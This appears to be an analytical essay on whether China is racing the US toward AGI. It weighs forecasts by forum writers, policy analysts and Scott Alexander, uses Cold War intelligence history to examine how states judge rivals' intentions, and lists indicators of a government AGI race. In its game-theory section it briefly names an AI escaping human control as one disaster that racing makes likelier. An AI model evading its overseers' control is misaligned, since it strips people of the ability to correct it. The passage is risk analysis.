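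The author asked Lovely what would change his mind. Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as moving large amounts of computing power into government-owned or government-contracted projects. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one group of developers uses nearly half of China's AI computing power and more than 80% of new chips go to one site. The author called this an obsession with semantics, because China had "obviously caught up". But a country can catch up without racing, and nothing known by late November 2026 comes close to meeting Lovely's test. The test is strict, though, because a government could want to reach AGI first and spend heavily on it for years before putting half the country's chips into one project.

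### Was fast following what everyone expected?

Dana defended the old predictions as a group, summarizing them as the claim that China would not be the first to build unsafe AGI because it lacked computing power and the Party valued stability and control. Dana considered both premises still true and asked, "Did anyone suggest that China would not be able to fast-follow American AI?"

Eva_B had predicted that slow chips would keep China from training anything much larger than the models of 2023. Gwern expected China to follow, but mostly by a year or more, whereas R1 followed o1 by a few months. Another commenter wrote that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so a correct forecast would have sounded like a guess that some unknown laboratory would do something great at some unknown time. Careful forecasters may have avoided such a vague prediction.

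Mateusz Bagiński asked for moderately strong evidence that Chinese laboratories or the Party wanted AGI, and not just useful AI that kept up with the West. The author answered that Chinese models were open and as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Bagiński replied that a country can want excellent language models without believing in AGI. He was right, but the author had missed better evidence. Liang Wenfeng had said in 2024 that AGI was DeepSeek's goal.

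Much of the author's other evidence was weak. The author cited a 2018 newspaper article about China's ambition to be a global leader by 2030 as evidence that it was now in the lead. The author also called it "demonstrably untrue" that the Party prioritised stability and censorship, although R1 was heavily censored. Someone later pasted in a post from X claiming that China had never been behind, because WuDao had been the most sophisticated model of its day. Toner, Xiao and Ding had used WuDao as an example of hype in 2023.

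The charge that nobody had revised their views was false even in this thread. Besides Leahy and Lovely, the commenter Jonas Hallgren changed his mind about the strength of Chinese research, after assuming that DeepSeek was only distilling OpenAI's models. The author was right that the forum needed a proper review of its forecasts, but did not provide one.

### "Not presently racing"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, restated the sceptical case in The Wire China in the second half of 2025. They wrote that "China is not presently racing towards AGI" and argued that American companies were racing each other and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. The table compares their argument with Eva_B's.

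| | Eva_B, 2023 | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Weak | Some match the Western frontier |
| Catching up | Harder every year, for lack of chips | Already happened for some models |
| Beijing's aim | No interest in AGI of this kind | Not racing at present; AGI not a national priority |
| Advice to Americans | Stop speeding up for fear of China | Cooperate with China on AI risks |

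Almost all their evidence was about the Chinese state. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project, and the government had responded to strong Chinese models by promoting their use. In February 2025, Chinese AI experts launched an association, with government support, to work with other countries on preventing serious risks.

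This claim is narrower than Eva_B's. The word "presently" leaves room for a later race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke did not repeat the claim that Chinese models were far behind. They put a model that Zhipu released in early 2024 level with the Western frontier, which is generous by Epoch AI's measurements. They did not argue that America could safely slow down alone, and their case for cooperation does not depend on China being weak. Neither of them wrote the 2023 post, so it would be unfair to call this a retreat. But the argument had lost its most testable parts, which makes it easier to defend and harder to check.

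The main weakness of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument is that it compares American companies with the Chinese government. Among Chinese companies, at least DeepSeek was trying to build AGI, and the American government was not clearly racing either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves thought the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI than Biden's. Lovely's version of the argument avoids this problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cited work on an AI Law as a sign of stronger governance, although a draft was already overdue. Their statement that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target needed qualifying after March 2026, when the Five-Year Plan promised to explore ways to reach it.

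### Toner's later estimates

In 2023, Toner and her co-authors estimated that China was years behind. By 27 February 2025, she was saying in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board (with Helen Toner)* that China was "right behind us" and that DeepSeek had "just about replicated" OpenAI's reasoning models within a few months. By September 2025, according to a summary by her interviewer, Wiblin, she thought the lag had grown again to about nine months, or perhaps longer, because OpenAI had since released stronger reasoning models that no Chinese company had matched.

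She still did not think that American hesitation would put China ahead at once. She compared the two countries to hikers in a snowy forest, where the first finds the path and treads down the snow for those behind. People instead imagine two cars on a racetrack, she said, where one can pass as soon as the other slows down. Her image is close to that of the slower cyclist in the 2023 article. The argument is reasonable for a short delay, but a country that catches up can still advance on its own, though more slowly.

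Toner told 80,000 Hours that she was happy to say America was competing with China. But she said a race also needs a finish line, such as the first AI that can improve itself, and she thought it unclear whether AI has one. On Beijing's intentions, she tended to side with the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate. She saw no evidence that China's leaders were pursuing AGI the way DeepSeek and the leading American companies were.

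Toner was less hopeful about cooperation than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who wrote of a "strong appetite" for it. She said America had sent some of its best AI policy specialists to government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, while China had sent diplomats who specialised in America and knew almost nothing about AI. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she described a more recent discussion whose Chinese organisers could not agree among themselves whether to talk only about superintelligence or also about economic development.

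Ding also acknowledged the progress of Chinese models in his later essay. Max Tegmark had less to reconsider after R1, because his case against racing did not depend on Chinese AI being weak.

### A race whatever Beijing intends

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of Toner's colleagues at CSET, made one of the better counterarguments. Responding to two op-eds that contrasted an America fixated on AGI with a China focused on applications, they argued that China was pursuing both, and Toner agreed. If they are right, the AI Plus plan is weak evidence against Chinese interest in AGI, since a large country can put AI into factories while its laboratories work on AGI.

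Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute made a broader case in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), writing that Chinese developers had nearly caught up at the Communist Party's urging and with its help, partly through distillation and smuggled chips. He quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, who told a House committee that "we are in a race" and that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win the 21st century. On this view, it hardly matters whether Beijing wants AGI. Ordinary AI is already useful in war and industry, so a rival that copies each American advance and releases the result for free is a threat even if it never tries to be first.

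Some of Rosen's evidence is poor. To show that the Party was outspending America on AI research, he cited a study in which China led by $1.03 trillion to $1.01 trillion, but those totals cover all research and development. He also suggested that Beijing was using Senator Bernie Sanders to obstruct American data centres, mainly on the evidence that Sanders had invited two Chinese experts to a public discussion of AI risk. The same month, Kyle Chan of Brookings said on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it was hard to call the competition a race because the two countries had such different goals.

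Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but they set out its logic more carefully than many of its advocates do. If whoever controls AGI can dominate everyone else, the payoffs to two countries, A and B, might be as follows, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing no matter what B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B races. If these payoffs are right, America should race whether or not China does, so the long argument about Beijing's intentions doesn't affect the decision.

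Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing also makes disasters more likely, including for the winner. An AI might escape control, for example, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that this danger lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 whenever either of them races. If B holds back, A now gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and −1.5 by holding back. Each country should then do whatever it expects the other to do, so evidence about intentions matters again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that agreements and deterrence can change the rival's behavior.

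### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted for the sake of argument that America was in a race and asked how much safety rules would slow it down. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. Two non-profits that did similar testing had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company's testing, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected OpenAI to spend training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total cost closer to 1%.

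Alexander added another 1% for stricter rules later. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years, and log₁₀(1.02) is about 0.0086, so the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

That calculation works for rules that cost money, but less well for rules that impose a delay. If a company must hold back a finished model for a month, its customers get it a month later even if the tests cost little, though the company can train its next model in the meantime. Costs can also accumulate, as Alexander admits. Ten measures that each raised training costs by 10% would together multiply them by about 2.6. On his scale, that increase corresponds to five to ten months, roughly the whole American lead measured in 2026.

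He also did not defend every kind of regulation. A Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination could discourage them from using AI at all, and he thought China was most likely to win on applications. But safety rules that force companies to protect their models from theft might extend America's lead. Toner told 80,000 Hours that America was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models.

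Alexander thought chip sales mattered far more than safety rules. He cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales could cut the ratio to about two. He therefore found it hard to take seriously people like David Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of the race with China while trying to loosen chip controls.

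None of this shows that America could safely take a long pause on its own, and Alexander did not claim it could. He pointed out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, asks for a treaty, so its plan depends on China agreeing to sign.

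## What the cases show about forecasting Chinese intentions

Most of the writers who misjudged Chinese AI began with accurate facts. In 2023 Chinese models were weak, good chips were scarce and the draft rules were severe. The writers went wrong in what they inferred from such facts about the future. Five such inferences recur in the debate. Each is reasonable in some circumstances, and the writers could often have checked whether those circumstances held.

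### From weak models and draft rules

Eva_B inferred from China's shortage of chips in 2023 that the country would find catching up harder every year. That would have been a good inference if Chinese developers had needed something that has no substitute and takes decades to learn to make. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the most advanced lithography machines and stealth aircraft as examples. The leaders in these fields have stayed ahead for decades because rivals need enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper.

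AI methods spread much faster, through publications, hired researchers and the models themselves. OpenAI kept quiet about how o1 worked, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors could learn from its release alone that reasoning models were worth building. Eva_B's pessimism was therefore much more justified for China's chipmaking equipment than for its language models.

Toner, Xiao and Ding judged the burden on Chinese developers partly from a draft that regulators softened five weeks later. Anyone who forecasts from a draft needs to know how much the agency usually changes its drafts. Ding knew this and predicted the changes well. It would also have been safe to judge the burden from rules already in force, such as those on deep synthesis.

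Even rules in force can mislead people about a government's aims. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic argued from Baidu's long wait for permission to release Ernie Bot that China was not racing but "speed-walking with a leash". The wait showed that officials would delay a public chatbot to control what it wrote. It was much weaker evidence that they would delay research, which the final rules exempted.

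### From speeches, and from Beijing to the laboratories

Both sides inferred policy from official statements. Lovely cited Xi Jinping's call for dialogue, while warning against trusting it too far, and ChinaTalk's Believer cited the Politburo's sentence about 通用人工智能. A government can easily make such statements whether or not it is racing. They are better evidence once officials attach money, deadlines or duties to them.

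The Skeptic checked what followed the Politburo's sentence. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article referred to the meeting, explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI, and said general-purpose AI was at an early stage. The industry ministry then offered money for small data centres. In this case, the follow-up was more informative than the original statement.

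A leader's personal attention is a poor guide too. The Skeptic recalls that Li Keqiang, then the premier, praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before the government's crackdown hit the company. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which committed China to open-source AI, raises the same difficulty. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the newsletter's staff discussed whether the promise would last. The promise would face a real test if a Chinese company were about to release a model that Beijing considered dangerous.

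Gwern inferred from the leaders' lack of interest in AGI that no Chinese company would spend heavily on it. This reasoning works for a laboratory that depends on the state for its money and chips. The Skeptic applies it well to the Bank of China's programme, arguing that cautious state banks are unlikely to bet on speculative research. But DeepSeek did not need to persuade a bank, because High-Flyer paid its costs. CSET instead inferred the government's aims from DeepSeek's, which would be reasonable only if the government directed DeepSeek's research.

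### From a lack of evidence

When Gwern wrote "There is no race", he treated a lack of evidence as proof. How much a lack of evidence should count depends on whether a search would have found evidence if it existed. The "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than it was, provides examples of both a poor search and a good one.

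For a long time, the Americans' best information on Soviet factories and bases came from German maps made during the Second World War, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The maps stopped at the Urals, so finding no bomber factories on them would have been weak evidence that there were none. Howard Stoertz, who in 1956 joined the staff that wrote American intelligence estimates, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that over the next two years analysts realised the expected bombers were not leaving the factories or reaching military units. That was good evidence, because a large bomber force is hard to hide.

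A Chinese crash programme would need data centres that are hard to hide. No one had found data centres for such a programme by late 2026, which is good evidence against its existence but only weak evidence about what China's leaders want.

### Did those who saw a race say what to expect?

Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI, but he did not say who was racing or what evidence would show it. Members of the Trump administration have been no clearer. In clips played on Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially". Bessent's statement is easier to test, but it is about the gap between the two countries rather than China's aims.

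In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, the LessWrong member thedudeabides argued that a race was under way because China had caught up and, by some measures, might be winning. Defining a race this way makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, because every good Chinese model counts as confirmation, whatever Beijing wants.

Experts have not settled on a definition either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses the dangers of a race without a shared definition of it. Its editors mention another article that counts five separate AI races between America and China.

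*AI 2027* was far more specific. It described a scenario in which China builds a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026, and gave the shares of the country's computing power and new chips that would go to the project. Nothing like this was publicly known by late November 2026. The scenario was one possible future, so a missed date does not refute its general idea, but readers can at least check the date.

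The Believer was partly right. By treating a few ambiguous signals as the start of a trend, the Believer came closer than the Skeptic to anticipating the AGI clause in the Five-Year Plan and the warning in *Qiushi*. But China has not concentrated resources in the way that would make this a race.

JISS, an Israeli think tank, argues that professionals assessing an adversary should state plainly what would disprove their assessment. ChinaTalk did so without prompting, and Lovely did so when thedudeabides pressed him. Eva_B also deserves some credit for making a forecast specific enough to be proven wrong. Helberg and Burgum have neither made such a forecast nor said what would disprove their claims.

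### How governments read each other

Political scientists have studied the same problem in older rivalries. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how America under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

In an article based on the same research, Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how states judge a rival's intentions. Two assume that observers look for steps a rival would not take lightly, either changes in its weapons or actions such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third, her own, holds that leaders and intelligence services attend to different things, and it fitted the cases best. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meetings. Reagan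 changed his mind about Soviet intentions partly because of his private talks with Mikhail Gorbachev, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed even Gorbachev's major concessions.

Intelligence services relied mainly on counts of weapons. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because he expected the German army to peak then. He was right, but he too had inferred Germany's plans from its strength. American analysts sometimes reasoned circularly, estimating future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferring intentions from those estimates. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, reports that analysts spent virtually all of their effort on capabilities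 and more often assumed Soviet intentions than stated them.

Some writers have judged China's AI intentions from second-hand accounts. Gwern relied on Steve Hsu's conversations in China, and Max Tegmark relied on Elon Musk's story about Chinese officials. Others have counted chips, parameters and dollars. Circular arguments are also common. Someone who assumes that China wants AGI will see a new data centre as preparation for it, then cite the data centre as proof that China wants AGI.

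The comparison is limited because Yarhi-Milo studied how Western governments judged rivals' plans to expand their power, not how bloggers judged a technology programme. She also did not ask who had judged correctly, so her work explains why people notice certain evidence but not which evidence is best.

In *War and Misperception* (1988), Robert Jervis thought that states overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. They forget how threatening their own actions look, and they notice dramatic threats more than quiet cooperation. This gives the sceptics only limited support, because Jervis also noted that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and because Britain's appeasers underestimated Hitler's hostility.

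Jervis recounts an argument by Richard Perle, an American defence official, that America should build up its forces if it was unsure of Soviet intentions, since at worst it would waste money. Michael Kuiken makes a similar case for an American AGI project. Jervis objected to Perle's argument because a build-up can frighten a rival that was not hostile. He recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

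### What the missile gap adds

Lovely used the missile gap as a warning about exaggerated threats. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, estimated these missiles more accurately. They then did poorly on shorter-range missiles, so their method was not better in general.

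In its internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA admitted that its estimates had contributed to the scare but denied that they had caused it. It attributed the scare to the burst of Soviet missile and space activity from the summer of 1957, and to public comparisons of the forces the Soviets might have with those America planned to build. The CIA had an interest in shifting the blame, but both explanations are plausible.

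With R1, too, one dramatic success changed how Americans saw the whole rivalry. People also still compare one side's plans with the other's achievements. The Skeptic compared Alibaba's promised spending with what American companies had already spent, which if anything made Alibaba look stronger. But both lessons are about judging a rival's strength, not its aims.

### Why intentions are hard to score

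Many intentions are conditional. Yarhi-Milo separates states that are determined to expand from opportunistic ones, which would like to gain power but hold back when they expect to lose too much by trying. By analogy, a Chinese government might have no AGI programme today but start one if America did, or if AGI began to look cheap to build. A claim that China was not racing could then be true when it was written, but whether China raced later would depend partly on what America did.

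Observers also confuse what a rival wants with what it can do. ChinaTalk's Skeptic probably did so in blaming low Chinese spending on a lack of belief in AGI rather than a lack of chips. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) gives a different example. Americans took North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run great risks to expand. He now seems to have approved the invasion only because he was convinced America would not resist.

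A shock can change people's intentions. Allen Zhu, a well-known Chinese investor, called believers in AGI "delusional" a year before R1. In February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. An accurate account of his views in 2024 would have been a poor forecast of his views in 2025, and the same may be true of some officials.

A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose one person gave a 90% chance that China would have no crash programme by the end of 2026, and another gave 50%. If there is none, the result favours the first person by a ratio of only 1.8 (0.9 to 0.5). Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should then put the first one's chances at about 64%. Jervis also warned in 1988 that historians may be unable to establish a state's intentions even with access to all the records.

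Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose China has a 20% chance of starting a crash programme if America does not, and a 60% chance if America does. A forecaster who predicts a Chinese programme and persuades America to start its own will be right 60% of the time, while one who predicts no Chinese programme and persuades America to hold back will be right 80% of the time. Both would usually look vindicated, despite making opposite forecasts.

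### A race that a forecast creates

Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because of what people do in response to it. They argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which creates a security dilemma in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other less secure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear the same outcome in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They write that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, partly because secrecy and technology controls have not reached the level of the nuclear arms race, but may feel compelled to start.

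Such a race would be hard to distinguish from one already under way. Jervis explained in 2001 that fear and ambition can produce the same hostile acts, so scholars need a government's archives to tell which motive was behind them. Rising tension doesn't identify the motive either. America and Japan responded to each other's threats throughout the 1930s, but Jervis thought this mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would not give up its dominance of China.

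Without archives, the best clue to Chinese intentions is the order of events. China's national chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before the American export controls, so the controls cannot have prompted its creation. Liang Wenfeng named AGI as DeepSeek's goal four months before the USCC proposed an American AGI programme. The Five-Year Plan's reference to AGI came after both that proposal and R1, so it could be a response to America, to DeepSeek's success or to neither.

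A government's reaction to restraint is another clue to its intentions. Credible reassurance should slow a government driven by fear but make little difference to one that wants to win. The closest thing to a test came in July 2025, when Washington allowed sales of the H20 again and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. The test was weak because China had little reason to trust a concession that Washington could withdraw.

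Reassurance might fail even if neither side wanted a race. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for safety, but technology or fear of the other's growing power makes safety impossible. AGI could create such a dilemma if neither government could check how close the other was to building it.

Chinese developers can learn from an American release, as they did from o1, without any change in what their government wants. Faster Chinese progress after an American push would therefore not prove that Beijing had joined a race.

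### What a government race would look like

The table lists five signs that China's government was racing to AGI. The first comes from Lovely, using the numbers in *AI 2027* as a guide, and the next two come from ChinaTalk. The fourth is based on Beijing's treatment of the H20, and the fifth on Rendall and colleagues' comparison with nuclear weapons.

| Indicator | Threshold | Reading in late 2026 |
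|---|---|---|
| Control of computing power | About half of China's AI computing power, or most of its new chips, goes to projects that the state runs or contracts | No sign of this; dozens of companies share the chips |
| Central organisation | A national AGI programme has a lead agency, a budget and a deadline | Not met; the Five-Year Plan gives none of these |
| Public tone | Top leaders make reaching AGI before other countries a national goal | Partly met; the plan promises to "explore" AGI and *Qiushi* discusses an intelligence explosion, but neither calls for China to be first |
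| Foreign chips | Beijing urges developers to buy every advanced chip they can | Not met in 2025; harder to judge since Nvidia stopped shipments in November 2026 |
| Secrecy | The state stops leading developers from publishing their models and research | Not met; Xi has endorsed open source, and anyone can download GLM-5.3 |

A lower threshold for the first indicator, such as a tenth of the country's computing power, would give an earlier warning, but an ordinary state laboratory or a military project could meet it and be mistaken for an AGI programme. Even the threshold of half would be hard to apply, because no published figure shows how much of China's computing power the state directs.

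Meeting it would not prove that China was trying to win, either. By Jordan Schneider's estimate of China's computing power, half would be only about 4% of the world's total. A country with so few chips might pool them just to avoid falling further behind. If Beijing pooled its chips in 2027, it might also be responding to the loss of Nvidia's chips the previous November.
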